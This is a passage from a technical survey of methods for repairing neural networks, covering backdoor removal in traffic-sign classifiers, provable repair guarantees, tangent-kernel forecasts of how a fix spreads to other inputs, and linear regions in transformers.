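The largest comparison concerns backdoors. An attacker adds a trigger, such as a white square in one corner, to some of the training images and labels them with a chosen class. The trained network works normally on clean images but gives that class whenever the trigger appears. Ma and colleagues repaired each network using 50 misclassified images with the trigger, then tested it on clean images and on other images with the trigger. The table shows the results for traffic signs, and each cell gives percent accuracy on clean images, then on images with the trigger.

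| Network and trigger | Before repair | PRDNN | APRNN | ProRepair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, white square | 98.6 / 7.4 | 84.6 / 23.0 | 92.4 / 19.0 | 98.6 / 98.4 |
| ResNet18, blended noise | 98.5 / 1.2 | 62.0 / 9.8 | 58.5 / 6.6 | 97.2 / 89.8 |
| ResNet18, watermark | 98.9 / 0.5 | 64.4 / 9.2 | 77.1 / 12.8 | 97.6 / 91.9 |
| VGG11, white square | 97.5 / 7.6 | 23.0 / 15.6 | 19.8 / 18.3 | 97.3 / 95.2 |
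| VGG11, blended noise | 97.6 / 1.2 | 8.4 / 10.6 | 5.4 / 11.8 | 96.7 / 88.8 |
| VGG11, watermark | 97.6 / 0.6 | 16.7 / 10.7 | 8.8 / 11.6 | 96.1 / 73.8 |

Across all 24 combinations of network, data set and trigger, ProRepair lowered clean accuracy by an average of 1.9 percentage points and classified 73% of the other triggered images correctly. The rival methods sometimes did well on clean images. On one set of color photographs with the white square, ResNet18's clean accuracy was 92.4% after repair with PRDNN and 92.9% with APRNN, compared with 90.5% with ProRepair. But PRDNN and APRNN corrected only about a third of the other triggered images, compared with 90% for ProRepair.

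Ma and colleagues suggest that fixed activation patterns may explain the poor generalization. Earlier studies found that triggers often produce unusually high activations in particular units. A repair that must keep those units active can only cancel their effects in later layers. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fixed activation patterns. To save memory, PRDNN and APRNN changed only 200 or 400 rows of one layer's weight matrix, while ProRepair changed nearly every layer by gradient descent. Any of these differences could have contributed.

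### Why early layers help in one experiment and hurt in the other

PRDNN's repairs to SqueezeNet worked worst in early layers, but ProRepair apparently removed a backdoor best by editing early layers. "Early" means different things in the two experiments, because PRDNN changed only one layer, which had to produce the whole correction, while ProRepair could distribute the correction over many layers.

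After a PRDNN repair, the later units stay on or off according to the old weights, even when the values reaching them have changed, whereas after a ProRepair repair they respond to the new values as usual. ProRepair is also designed to produce features close to the original ones that the later layers already handle well. PRDNN instead searches for a small change in weights, which a long chain of later layers can amplify.

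The type of error may matter as much as the repair method. The SqueezeNet photographs have no common feature, so the repair had to meet hundreds of unrelated constraints, whereas the triggered images all contain the same pattern. In terms of the formula, a backdoor is easy to remove if there is a direction v for which v · h(x) is large when the trigger is present and close to zero otherwise. Such a direction is likely to exist in early layers, where the network still represents the trigger as a white square. By the last layers, the network may have turned it into features of the attacker's chosen class, and a change that suppresses those features would also affect genuine members of that class.

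Neither paper directly tests any of these explanations. A useful experiment would be to remove the same backdoor with a single-layer edit at each depth, once with the activation patterns held fixed and once with them free to change.

### Repairs that allow units to switch

*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) guarantees a repair across a whole polytope without holding any activation pattern constant. Its method, PREPARED, calculates upper and lower bounds on every unit's output that hold for all inputs in the polytope. The bounds are linear constraints on the new weights, so the solver can choose both together.

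Take a single unit relu(wx − 1) with inputs from 1 to 2, where w is now 1 and the output must not exceed 0.5. For any w, the largest value of wx is at one end of the interval, so an upper bound y on the unit's output must satisfy

y ≥ w − 1, y ≥ 2w − 1, y ≥ 0

Requiring y ≤ 0.5 gives w ≤ 0.75, so the smallest change sets w to 0.75. The unit now switches at 4/3, which is inside the repaired interval. The interval therefore contains parts of two linear regions, but the guarantee still covers all of it.

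These upper bounds are exact for a ReLU. For the lower bound, the method uses a line cz through zero, where z is the lower bound on the weighted sum and c is a constant between 0 and 1. This line never exceeds relu(z) but can be well below it. After the first edited layer, only the biases can change, because the incoming bounds already depend on unknown weights. Because the bounds can be loose, the solver may miss a repair that exists or return a larger change than necessary.

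Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on 423 cases from a verification competition in which a network violates a required property. It repaired all 423, each within 45 seconds. A fine-tuning method with a verifier repaired 185 within ten minutes, and APRNN with a verifier repaired 117. These figures do not measure drawdown.

### What the guarantees cover

All four methods guarantee correct outputs on the inputs that the engineer specifies. They differ in what else they guarantee.

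| Method | Specified inputs | Size of the weight change | Outputs on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | Single inputs, lines, polygons | Smallest for one layer of the value channel | No guarantee, but borders stay fixed |
| APRNN | Single inputs, polytopes with few corners | Minimized along with output changes at the specified inputs, for the chosen patterns | No guarantee |
| ProRepair | Single inputs, boxes | No guarantee | No guarantee |
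| PREPARED | Polytopes | Smallest that satisfies its bounds | No guarantee |

The first guarantee is of little use for single inputs, because anyone can check a finite list by running the network. Fine-tuning until every repaired input is correct provides the same guarantee. A linear program also proves that no smaller change to the layer would work, or that no change would. The first guarantee is much more useful for infinite sets of inputs.

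The size of the weight change does limit the output change on other inputs, but this limit has nothing to do with regions. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values. A weight matrix W multiplies the length of a change by at most its norm ‖W‖. So if a fix changes layer k of an L-layer network by D, then the output at any input x moves by at most

‖W_L‖ × … × ‖W_(k+1)‖ × ‖D‖ × ‖h(x)‖

no matter how many units switch. When we lowered the second unit's bias in f by 0.5, its outgoing weight was 1, so no output anywhere could move by more than 0.5. In a deep network the product is usually far too large to be useful. With ten later layers of norm 3, it multiplies the change by 59,049.

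An engineer who wants a useful guarantee for other inputs must therefore include them in the specification. Tao and colleagues did this for the five-input collision-avoidance network. They divided all the inputs covered by its five safety rules into 27,600 small polytopes, and APRNN repaired the network on all of them in 102 seconds. The repaired network provably obeys the five rules, but where a rule permits more than one advisory, it may give a different one than the original network did.

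## Shared active units as a predictor of spread

An engineer can't list in advance every input that matters, so it would be useful to forecast where a fix will spread. Calculus gives such a forecast when the fix is a small step of gradient descent. In a ReLU network, the forecast for another input depends largely on which units are active on both that input and the repaired one.

### The tangent kernel

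The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the output at x changes as each parameter increases. One step of gradient descent on x changes the parameters by

−η e ∇f(x)

where η is the learning rate and e is how fast the error measure rises with the output at x. A small change in the parameters moves the output at another input x′ by approximately the inner product of that change with ∇f(x′). The output at x′ therefore moves by about

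−η e K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

K is the tangent kernel. The factor −ηe is the same for every x′, so K(x, x′) / K(x, x) is the ratio of the change at x′ to the change at the repaired input x. The approximation is first order, so it ignores terms that shrink with the square of the step.

For a network with one hidden layer, we can write the kernel out in full. Let unit j output relu_j(x) = relu(w_j · x + b_j), and let a_j be its outgoing weight. There are three kinds of parameter:

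- The derivative for the outgoing weight a_j is relu_j(x).
- The derivatives for the incoming weights w_j are a_j x if the unit is active on x, and zero otherwise.
- The derivative for the bias b_j is a_j if the unit is active on x, and zero otherwise.

Multiplying each derivative at x by the same derivative at x′ and adding the results gives

K(x, x′) = Σ relu_j(x) relu_j(x′) + (x · x′ + 1) Σ a_j²

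where the second sum covers only the units active on both inputs. A unit that is inactive on either input adds nothing to the first sum either. If the two inputs share no active unit, the kernel is zero and a small step on one leaves the other's output alone. The exception is a network with a trainable bias on its output. This adds 1 to the kernel for every pair of inputs, because changing that bias shifts all outputs equally.

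Neither sum can be negative. If x · x′ is also never negative, as with images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, a small step that lowers the output on one image can't raise it on another.

Deeper networks don't have this property. Each layer adds its own term to the kernel, and the formula for changing one layer shows what the term is. With a single output, it is

(h(x) · h(x′)) × (B(x) · B(x′))

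where h is the list of values entering the layer and B gives the effect of its weighted sums on the output. The second factor can be negative, so a step that lowers one output may raise another. Bindra and Panwar (2026), in *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks*, use this layer-by-layer form to ask which layer an engineer should change.

### The kernel in the three-unit network

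Suppose again that f(1.5) must fall from 2 to 1.5, and that gradient descent changes only the three outgoing weights. The kernel is then just the first sum. At 1.5 the hidden units output 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so K(1.5, 1.5) = 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5. At 3 they output 3, 2 and 1, so K(1.5, 3) = 1.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5. A step that lowers f(1.5) by 0.5 therefore lowers f(3) by 0.5 × 5.5 / 2.5 = 1.1.

| Input | Units whose state differs from 1.5 | Units active on both | Kernel with 1.5 | Change in output |
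|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 2 | 1.9 | −0.38 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 2 | 3.3 | −0.66 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 5.5 | −1.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 19.5 | −3.9 |

The largest changes are outside the repaired region, which runs from 1 to 2. The inputs 0.5 and 3 each differ from 1.5 in whether one unit is active, but the output changes seven times as much at 3 as at 0.5. The number of shared active units explains why the output doesn't change at −0.5, but that number is the same for 1.2 and 10. Only the kernel, which also includes how strongly each shared unit fires, gives the correct size of each change.

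These figures are exact because the output is linear in the outgoing weights. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) proves a matching result for whole tasks. If the hidden units' outputs stay fixed and the network fitted the old task perfectly, its error on that task rises by exactly half the average squared change in its outputs on that task. Only the part of the weight change along directions used by the old inputs contributes to this increase.

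Shared active units therefore allow a fix to spread but don't guarantee that it will. Lowering f's first outgoing weight by 1/3 and raising its third by 1 also lowers f(1.5) by 0.5. The two changes cancel at 3, so f(3) stays the same even though 1.5 and 3 share two active units, but f(10) rises by 4.67. A gradient step computed from 1.5 alone cannot produce this edit, because it leaves the third weight unchanged.

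The kernel also doesn't show whether the spread is wanted. If f(3) was too high as well, lowering it counts as generalization. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) finds the most forgetting between tasks that share features but use them in conflicting ways. Tasks with separate features interfere less, as do nearly identical tasks.

### Counting shared paths in deep networks

With several hidden layers, paths are the natural thing to count. A path starts at one input coordinate, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at the output. It is active if every unit on it is active. In a ReLU network without biases, each active path contributes its input coordinate times the product of the weights along it, and the output is the sum of these contributions.

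Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, separate this sum into two lists. One has an entry for each path that equals its input coordinate if the path is active and zero if it isn't. The other contains the product of the weights along each path. The neural path kernel is the inner product of the first list at x with the first list at x′, and it simplifies to

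H(x, x′) = (x · x′) × (number of paths active on both, from any one input coordinate)

In a fully connected network, the number of active paths through the hidden layers that two inputs share is the product of the number of active units they share in each layer. Overlap therefore matters more as depth grows. Suppose there are four hidden layers and every input activates 50 units in each. Two inputs that share 40 of the 50 in every layer share 41% of their active paths, while two that share 25 share only 6%.

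Lakshminarayanan and Singh prove that the tangent kernel approaches a constant times H under four assumptions:

1. The activation patterns are fixed, so training changes only the weights along the paths.
2. The starting weights are statistically independent of the patterns.
3. Each starting weight is +σ or −σ with equal probability.
4. The width of the hidden layers goes to infinity, with σ shrinking in proportion to one over its square root.

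The constant is d σ^(2(d−1)), where d is the number of layers of weights. A path's product has d weights, so it has d derivatives, one for each weight. Each derivative is the product of the other d − 1 weights, whose square is σ^(2(d−1)). For one hidden layer, this gives 2σ² (x · x′) per shared unit. This agrees with the formula above, where the second sum contributes σ² (x · x′) per shared unit and the first contributes the same amount on average.

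The other assumptions are needed because two different paths can share a weight. Suppose that two inputs activate the same first-layer unit but different units in the second layer. No path is active on both, so H is zero. But a step on one input changes the weights into the shared first-layer unit, which can change the output on the other input. With random, independent weights, such effects are positive as often as negative and average out in a wide network, but they may not average out in a trained network.

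A standard ReLU network violates the second assumption from the start, because the same weights determine both the patterns and the values. To satisfy it, Lakshminarayanan and Singh use one network to decide which units are active and another to compute the output, much like PRDNN's two channels. Violating the assumption made little difference to accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, a convolutional network with fixed random patterns reached 67.1% whether or not its weights started out independent of the patterns.

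Keeping the patterns random lowered accuracy much more. When Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained new weights from scratch using the patterns from a trained network, they got 79.7% accuracy, close to the 80.3% of an ordinary ReLU network. So most of what the network had learned could be recovered from which units were active on which images. This is a reason to compare activation patterns after training, although the theorem connecting them to the tangent kernel no longer applies then.

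### Local elasticity

He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, measured the spread of single gradient steps directly. They trained a classifier, took one more step on an input x, and calculated

relative change = |change in output at x′| / |change in output at x|

They call a network locally elastic if this ratio is large when x′ resembles x and falls gradually as the two become less alike. For a one-hidden-layer network with random weights, trained only through its incoming weights and biases, they derive the approximation

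relative change ≈ |x · x′ + 1| / (‖x‖² + 1) × (share of the units active on x that are also active on x′)

A network with the same layers but no ReLUs has only the first factor. That factor doesn't shrink with distance, and it grows without limit as x′ moves away in the direction of x. The second factor can keep a step local.

To test this, He and Su trained networks to separate two classes of points on wavy closed curves in three dimensions. They compared the relative change at points of one class with the distance to them along the curve. The correlation was −0.97 for a ReLU network and −0.48 for a linear network of the same size. On two folded surfaces, it was −0.92 for the ReLU network and −0.14 for the linear one. The average relative change on the curves was 0.44 for the ReLU network and 0.68 for the linear one.

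Activation patterns also became steadily less similar as points got farther apart, with a correlation of −0.97. That fits the formula, but it means the effects of shared units and distance can't be separated in this experiment. When He and Su replaced the ReLUs with sigmoids, which are smooth and have no linear regions, the correlation between relative change and distance was −0.99. So local elasticity doesn't depend on borders between linear regions, although it does require a nonlinear activation function.

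The three-unit network isn't locally elastic. A step on the outgoing weights at x = 1.5 produces a relative change of 0.3 at x = 0.5, 2.2 at x = 3 and 7.8 at x = 10. All of the network's units switch on as x increases, so any unit active at 1.5 stays active at every larger input. In a wide random network, units switch on in many different directions, and the share of active units that two inputs have in common falls as the inputs move apart.

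He and Su's evidence from a large image classifier is mixed. They updated ResNet-152 on photographs of tabby cats and compared the effects on tiger cats and warplanes. In one example, the predictions changed far more for the tiger cat, although the warplane was closer to the tabby in pixel values. A statistical test over 50 updates also indicated larger relative changes for tiger cats. But the reported average relative change is higher for warplanes (6.6) than for tiger cats (4.4). The test compares ranks, so a few extreme ratios might explain the conflict.

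Su (2021), in *Neurashed*, reports a similar pattern by animal type in VGG-19 and offers a toy model based on features as an explanation. In this model, an update on a leopard strengthens every feature the leopard activates. A tiger shares more of these features than a brown bear does, so the tiger's scores change more. This is the shared-path argument with features in place of units, but the model is only an illustration and is not derived from real networks.

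### How spread changes during training

The kernel depends on the current weights, so it changes as the network learns. He and Su used it to sort unlabeled images of two digits into two groups. With random weights, it separated 5s from 8s with 50.4% accuracy, about the same as guessing. After the network had learned to distinguish both digits from other digits, accuracy was 71.0%.

*Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tracked the relative change throughout training. For classifiers, it replaced the change in output with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much probabilities differ, between the class probabilities before and after a step. In ResNet-18 networks trained on photographs and house numbers, the relative change stayed roughly constant between images of the same class, while it fell during training between images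 of different classes. He and Su's original measure didn't separate the two cases.

In a network trained to predict the sum of the absolute values of 50 random numbers, the relative change was small at first, rose quickly while the error was falling, and then stayed high. Engineers usually repair networks after training, so a fix to this network would spread more than its early behavior suggested. In a classifier, by contrast, training seems to make fixes more selective between classes.

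### Overlap and kernels as forecasts

Researchers who study catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network learns something new, have measured shared activity for decades. Robert French proposed activation overlap in 1991. In *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) define it as the product of a hidden unit's activations on two inputs, averaged over all hidden units. For one hidden layer, this equals the tangent kernel's first sum divided by the number of hidden units.

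Ashley and colleagues compared activation overlap with three other measures: accuracy left on the old task, time needed to relearn it, and the change in error on one input after a step on another. They trained small networks with four versions of gradient descent and found that the ranking of the versions depended heavily on the measure. They recommend against relying on activation overlap alone. The kernel formula helps explain why. Activation overlap leaves out the second sum, which comes from the incoming weights, and the size of the error that drives each step. Two of the four versions, Adam and RMSProp, also give every parameter its own step size, so even the full tangent kernel would have to weight each parameter's term by its step size.

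A related measure compares which units two fixes change. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), training a model separately for different domains changed largely different units, yet the domains still interfered with each other. This is compatible with the kernel, because a fix can spread to another input through any changed unit that is active on that input, even if fixing that input would mostly change different units.

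Bindra and Panwar ran a much more direct test. They trained convolutional ReLU networks on five classes from CIFAR-10, then taught them new answers for 20 images at a time, changing one layer and stopping when the error on those images had fallen by 95%. They measured spread as the average squared change in the outputs on 1,000 other images of the original classes. Before each run, they used that layer's tangent kernel to predict the effect of the full series of training steps if the gradients never changed.

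Across 305 runs, the correlation between forecast and actual spread, both on logarithmic scales, was 0.79. The forecast was typically off by a factor of 1.1 in the fourth convolutional layer and 3.5 in the first. Runs on the first layer needed many steps, which moved the weights too far for the first-order approximation to hold.

The forecasts were better for ResNet-18 networks with biases and batch normalization, where Bindra and Panwar measured spread by the KL divergence on the old classes. The correlation was 0.95 over 356 runs, and the typical error was a factor of 1.3. They also used the forecasts to choose which part of the network to change, and picked the best part in 52 of 60 cases and one of the best two in 59. Such forecasts could also help with repairs like PRDNN's, whose drawdown depends heavily on which layer is repaired. The engineer still needs a sample of the images to protect,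 since the forecast is an average over them.

Convolutional layers complicate the idea of overlap because they apply the same weights to every small patch of an image. Bindra and Panwar made synthetic images that had almost no overlap with ordinary photographs when compared pixel by pixel. Teaching these images to the first layer still changed the network's old outputs about 14 times as much as teaching them to the fourth layer. Photographs contain few kinds of 3 × 3 patch, and the synthetic images shared some of them.

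### When a step switches units

The kernel treats every activation pattern as constant. A fix that changes the incoming weights or biases can turn units on or off, and the forecast may then be wrong.

Suppose f(1.5) should be 3 instead of 2, and only the second unit's bias can change. This unit is inactive at 0.5, so the kernel between 1.5 and 0.5 is zero for this parameter, which predicts no change in f(0.5). Raising the bias from −1 to 0 gives f(1.5) = 3, but it also moves the unit's kink from 1 to 0. The unit is now active at 0.5, and f(0.5) doubles from 0.5 to 1. The prediction holds only if the bias rises by 0.5 or less.

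For more ordinary steps, the forecast error can be confined to a narrow band. Suppose one gradient step changes all of f's hidden-unit parameters and is meant to lower f(1.5) by 0.5. The actual drop is 0.48. At 3, the forecast drop is 0.92 and the actual drop is 0.88. The step also moves the second unit's kink from 1 to about 1.15, which switches the unit off between those two points. At 1.05, inside that band, the forecast drop is 0.38 and the actual drop is 0.27.

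He and Su's derivation relies on an earlier proof that only a vanishing fraction of units switch in a very wide random network. In a wide network, even a few switches move an input to a different region, but they barely change the kernel, which sums contributions from all the units.

It is possible to rule out spread at any step size, but the conditions are strict. Bindra and Panwar prove that a fix leaves the old outputs unchanged, however large the steps, in a ReLU network without biases if:

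- the new input is orthogonal to every old input, meaning that their inner products are zero;
- the new input and the old inputs activate separate groups of units in every layer; and
- no connection between the two groups has a positive weight.

In the first layer, the old group's units must also have strictly negative weighted sums on the new input, and the new group's incoming weights must be orthogonal to every old input. Gradient descent then changes only weights within the new input's group, and the signs of the connections prevent either group from activating the other. In their simulation, the old outputs changed by no more than rounding error. With positive weights between the groups, the total squared change was between 0.054 and 2.05. Trainable biases would break the guarantee because a bias acts as an extra input that always equals 1. This extra input adds the +1 in x · x′ + 1,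 so even orthogonal inputs overlap.

For any small edit, including one found by linear programming rather than a gradient step, the inner product of the parameter change with ∇f(x′) gives the first-order effect at x′. *Watch Where You Linearize* (2026) tests such forecasts for model merging, which combines the weights of networks trained for different tasks. The cosine between forecast and actual changes in output, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.90 to 0.98 when the gradient came from the network about to change, but −0.14 to 0.17 when it came from the distant weights from which all the networks had started. For larger changes, one gradient was not accurate enough, but combining two from along the path was.

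Errors also build up over repeated fixes. Bindra and Panwar gave their convolutional networks 20 new lessons in a row and chose which layer to change for each one using only the kernel's forecast for that lesson. Accuracy on the old classes fell by 21.8 points, compared with 10.0 points when they always changed the fourth convolutional layer and 14.2 points when they changed all layers.

### Regions, differing units and the kernel compared

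The number of units whose states differ contains almost the same information as the number of shared active units. If m units are active on x and m′ on x′, and s are active on both, then

differing units = m + m′ − 2s

When every input activates about the same number of units, two inputs that differ in fewer units share more active ones, so either count can be used to predict spread. In the three-unit network, the number of active units varies, from one at 0.5 to two at 1.5 and three at 3. The input 1.5 therefore differs from each of the other two inputs in one unit, but it shares one active unit with 0.5 and two with 3.

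Region membership reduces this count to a yes or no, which in a wide network discards nearly all the information in it. If a hidden layer has 1,000 units and 500 are active on the repaired input, an input just across a border still shares at least 499 of them, while a distant input might share 200. Both are outside the region, but a gradient step will usually affect the nearer one almost as much as the repaired input itself.

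The network g computes the same function as f, but with every unit reversed. The kernel can distinguish the two networks, while linear regions and differing units cannot. In g, a step on the outgoing weights that lowers g(1.5) by 0.5 also lowers g(0.5) by 1.5 and leaves g(3) unchanged. In f, a step that lowers f(1.5) by 0.5 lowers f(0.5) by 0.15 and f(3) by 1.1.

Regions, unlike the kernel, determine where a correction must be affine. As in the example of three conflicting inputs in one region, it must be affine across inputs that share a region both before and after the fix. This can force the fix to spread. If f(1.5) falls by 0.5 and f(1.2) stays the same, f(1.9) has to fall by 1.17 unless the fix puts a region border between the inputs.

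Bindra and Panwar prove a related limit for networks with a narrow layer. If everything after that layer is linear, the possible outputs have no more dimensions than the layer has units. Once the old outputs span all of these dimensions, adding an output outside them forces some old outputs to change. In one linear example, the total squared change had to be at least 2.886. With a ReLU layer after the narrow one, the change fell to 0.0000 because the new input was in a different linear region from the old ones. Sharing a region can therefore force a fix to spread, though a fix can still spread to inputs in other regions.

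The evidence from trained networks favors the kernel, but each experiment tested only one predictor. He and Su compared spread with distance, and Bindra and Panwar compared it with the kernel's prediction. Neither experiment checked whether, among inputs equally far from the repaired one, those in its linear region changed more than those outside it.

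## Linear regions in transformers with smooth activations

Almost every result so far concerns ReLU networks. Large language models are transformers, which have very few piecewise linear parts, so strictly speaking they have no linear regions that could predict how far a fix spreads. Two papers from 2026 recover such regions under extra assumptions. Other work looks for larger, softer regions in real models.

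### How each part of a transformer breaks linearity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector (a list of numbers). A transformer passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. In each block, attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. Most current models also normalize the vector before each step.

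In attention, each token has a query q, and every token it can attend to supplies a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The output is an average of the values, in which vⱼ has the weight

pⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / τ) / Σ exp(q · kₗ / τ)

This formula is called softmax, and τ is its temperature. With τ = 1 and two keys, 1 and −1, whose values are also 1 and −1, the output for a query q is tanh(q), a curve with no straight part. Without the softmax, the output still wouldn't be piecewise linear. The queries, keys and values are each linear in the token vectors, and attention multiplies the three together, so the output would be cubic.

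RMSNorm, a common form of normalization, divides a vector by the square root of its mean squared entry. It sends (1, 0) to (1.41, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 1.41). It sends their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), to (1, 1), whereas an affine function would send it to the midpoint of the two outputs, (0.71, 0.71). Batch normalization, by contrast, is affine after training because it then uses fixed averages.

RMSNorm also bends the borders of the units that follow it. Suppose that a vector has three entries and a ReLU unit is active where the first normalized entry exceeds 1. In terms of the original vector, the unit is active where x₁ > 0 and 2x₁² > x₂² + x₃². The border is a circular cone and the unit is inactive outside it, so the inactive set isn't convex. A unit without a bias has a flat border if it comes directly after the normalization. But the residual stream then adds normalized and unnormalized terms,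 which generally curves the borders of later units.

A transformer's feed-forward network usually has a smooth activation function, such as GELU(x) = x P(x), where P(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The second derivative of GELU is the standard normal density times 2 − x², which is zero only at x = ±√2, so GELU is not linear on any interval.

Many recent models use gated layers instead. Each unit of a gated layer computes two weighted sums, applies an activation function to one and multiplies the result by the other. In SwiGLU, the activation function is swish, z / (1 + e^(−z)). Even with a ReLU in its place, the unit would compute relu(w · x)(v · x), which is zero on one side of a border and quadratic on the other. Each additional layer of this kind can double the degree of the polynomial.

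A piecewise quadratic network would still have borders, but correct outputs at the corners of a region wouldn't guarantee correct outputs inside it. For example, relu(x)(2 − x) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 2, but 1 at x = 1. PRDNN and APRNN both rely on the guarantee from corners to interior when they repair whole polytopes.

### Two ways to recover regions

In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) prove that a transformer with a single input token divides its input space into linear regions. In *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, Su and Liu (2026) count the regions of a transformer in which each attention head puts all its weight on one token. Both results require an assumption about each obstacle to linear regions.

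| Part of the block | Ma and Wolfinger | Su and Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Only one token, so its weight is always 1 | Keys are fixed, one query varies, and the best key gets all the weight |
| Normalization | Left out of the theorem | Left out of the model |
| Feed-forward activation | Piecewise linear | ReLU |

### A partition for a single token

Ma and Wolfinger begin with the model's last layer, which gives each token j in the vocabulary a score Wⱼ · h + bⱼ, where h is the final vector. The predicted token is the one with the highest score. They show that the sets of vectors with the same predicted token form a Laguerre-Voronoi diagram, also called a power diagram. Each cell of such a diagram has a center c and a weight ν, and a point h belongs to the cell with the smallest value of ‖h − c‖² − ν. If c = Wⱼ/2 and ν = bⱼ + ‖Wⱼ‖²/4, then

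‖h − c‖² − ν = ‖h‖² − (Wⱼ · h + bⱼ)

Since ‖h‖² is the same for every token, the smallest value belongs to the token with the highest score.

In any model whose last layer is affine, that layer's input space can be divided into cells according to which token scores highest. These cells are not linear regions, because the scores are a single affine function of the input vector h over the whole space. Two vectors in the same cell produce the same next token, but a fix can still change their scores by very different amounts.

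The linear regions come from the earlier layers. If the input is a single token, the softmax of its only attention score is always 1, so attention multiplies the token's vector by two fixed matrices, which is a linear operation. If the feed-forward networks are piecewise linear, the layers that combine them with attention are too. The proof is correct, but its assumptions exclude nearly all the ways people use language models.

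The single-token assumption is the most restrictive. In models that generate text from left to right, it holds for the first token of any prompt, because that token can attend only to itself. But the first token's vector must come from the model's vocabulary, which might contain 50,000 or 150,000 tokens. So single-token prompts occupy only a finite number of points in the infinite space that the theorem divides into regions.

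GPT-style models with GELU and Llama-style models with SwiGLU do not have piecewise-linear activations. Ma and Wolfinger therefore replace each smooth activation with a ReLU network that approximates it closely enough to keep the model's outputs within ε of the original on a chosen dataset. The resulting linear regions depend on the approximation. For example, approximating GELU between −3 and 3 with straight lines between equally spaced points on its curve takes 19 pieces for an error of at most 0.01 and 190 for an error of at most 0.0001. Both versions would behave almost identically to the original model, but one would have many more region borders than the other, and the original model has neither set of borders. For SwiGLU, the ReLU network also has to approximate the multiplication, since replacing swish alone would leave a piecewise quadratic function.

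Ma and Wolfinger acknowledge that RMSNorm isn't affine, but argue that it preserves the regions made by the preceding computations. They're right, because rescaling a vector can't change which earlier units were active. But this doesn't make the whole network piecewise linear, because units after the normalization can have curved borders, like the cone above.

For longer prompts, they split attention into two parts. One is the output that attention would have if the token attended only to itself. The other is the difference between this and the actual output, which they treat as a jump that moves the vector to another region:

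Δ = actual attention output − output with all the weight on the token itself

The split is exact because it only subtracts a term and adds it back. But Δ contains the whole softmax and depends on every token, so it retains the nonlinearity of attention. A fix to an early layer can change Δ in every later layer, and the partition gives no way to calculate by how much.

Ma and Wolfinger use this split in their Geometric Lens, a method for estimating what a vector partway through the model represents. The method makes the token attend only to itself in all the remaining layers and records which next token the model predicts. One of their test prompts describes a fictional world in which Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then asks which city the Louvre is in. On such prompts, none of the four language models tested gave the right city more than 19% of the time for any city. At layer 20,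 the lens recovered the right city in 6% to 61% of cases. It matched or beat two other methods of reading intermediate vectors on these tests.

These results suggest that a model can represent a correct fact without stating it. They give little evidence about linear regions, because the lens runs the rest of the model with altered attention and never locates the border of a region. The experiments don't edit any weights, and Ma and Wolfinger leave controlling model behavior to future work.

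### Counting regions with hard attention

Su and Liu allow many tokens but lower the temperature of the softmax toward zero. In this limit, the key with the highest score gets all the weight. They analyze it with tropical geometry, in which the maximum replaces addition and addition replaces multiplication. The connection is the formula

τ log(e^(a/τ) + e^(b/τ))

which approaches the larger of a and b as τ falls. For a = 1 and b = 2, it gives 2.31 at τ = 1 and 2.000005 at τ = 0.1.

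If the keys are fixed, the set of queries q for which q · kⱼ is the largest score, ties included, is a convex polyhedron, because each comparison between scores is a linear inequality in q. These cells again form a power diagram, now with centers kⱼ and weights ‖kⱼ‖².

In each cell, the attention output is the winning value vⱼ, which is constant, and it jumps at the borders. A ReLU network never jumps. To get a continuous piecewise-linear function, Su and Liu also analyze an artificial version of attention whose values grow or shrink exponentially as the temperature falls, and take the logarithm of the output. They are clear that a standard transformer doesn't work this way. The artificial version can also have borders where the winning key stays the same. With keys 1 and −1 and a suitable choice of values, its output is

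max(q, 1 − q) − max(q, −q)

This is 1 for negative q, falls steadily to 0 at q = 0.5, and stays at 0 after that. The winning key changes only at q = 0, but the slope also changes at q = 0.5.

Transformers run several attention heads in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. With N tokens and H heads, there are at most N^H combinations of winning keys. If there are at least as many heads as dimensions d in the token vector, a smaller bound applies, proportional to (HN)^(d−1). The exponent is d − 1 because multiplying a query by a positive number doesn't change which key wins, so only its direction matters. Over L blocks, with everything except N held constant, the maximum number of regions grows in proportion to

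N^(L × min(H, d − 1))

For 512 tokens, one head can make at most 512 cells, and the limit for eight heads is 512⁸, or about 5 × 10²¹.

As with ReLU networks, these are maximum counts. To show that networks can reach this rate of growth, Su and Liu choose weights by hand so that each block maps many cells onto the same box, which the next block divides again. This is the folding construction with attention added, so we can't infer from the count how many regions a trained transformer would have, even with hard attention.

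Assuming fixed keys also gives the wrong shape for the borders. In a real transformer, changing a token changes its key as well as its query, and Su and Liu note that the inequalities then become quadratic. Suppose a token with vector x can attend to itself or to another token with vector y, and queries and keys equal the token vectors. It attends to itself if x · x > x · y, or x · (x − y) > 0. In two dimensions, the border is a circle whose diameter runs from the origin to y. The token attends to y when x is inside the circle and to itself when x is outside, and the outside region isn't convex.

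### From hard attention back to softmax

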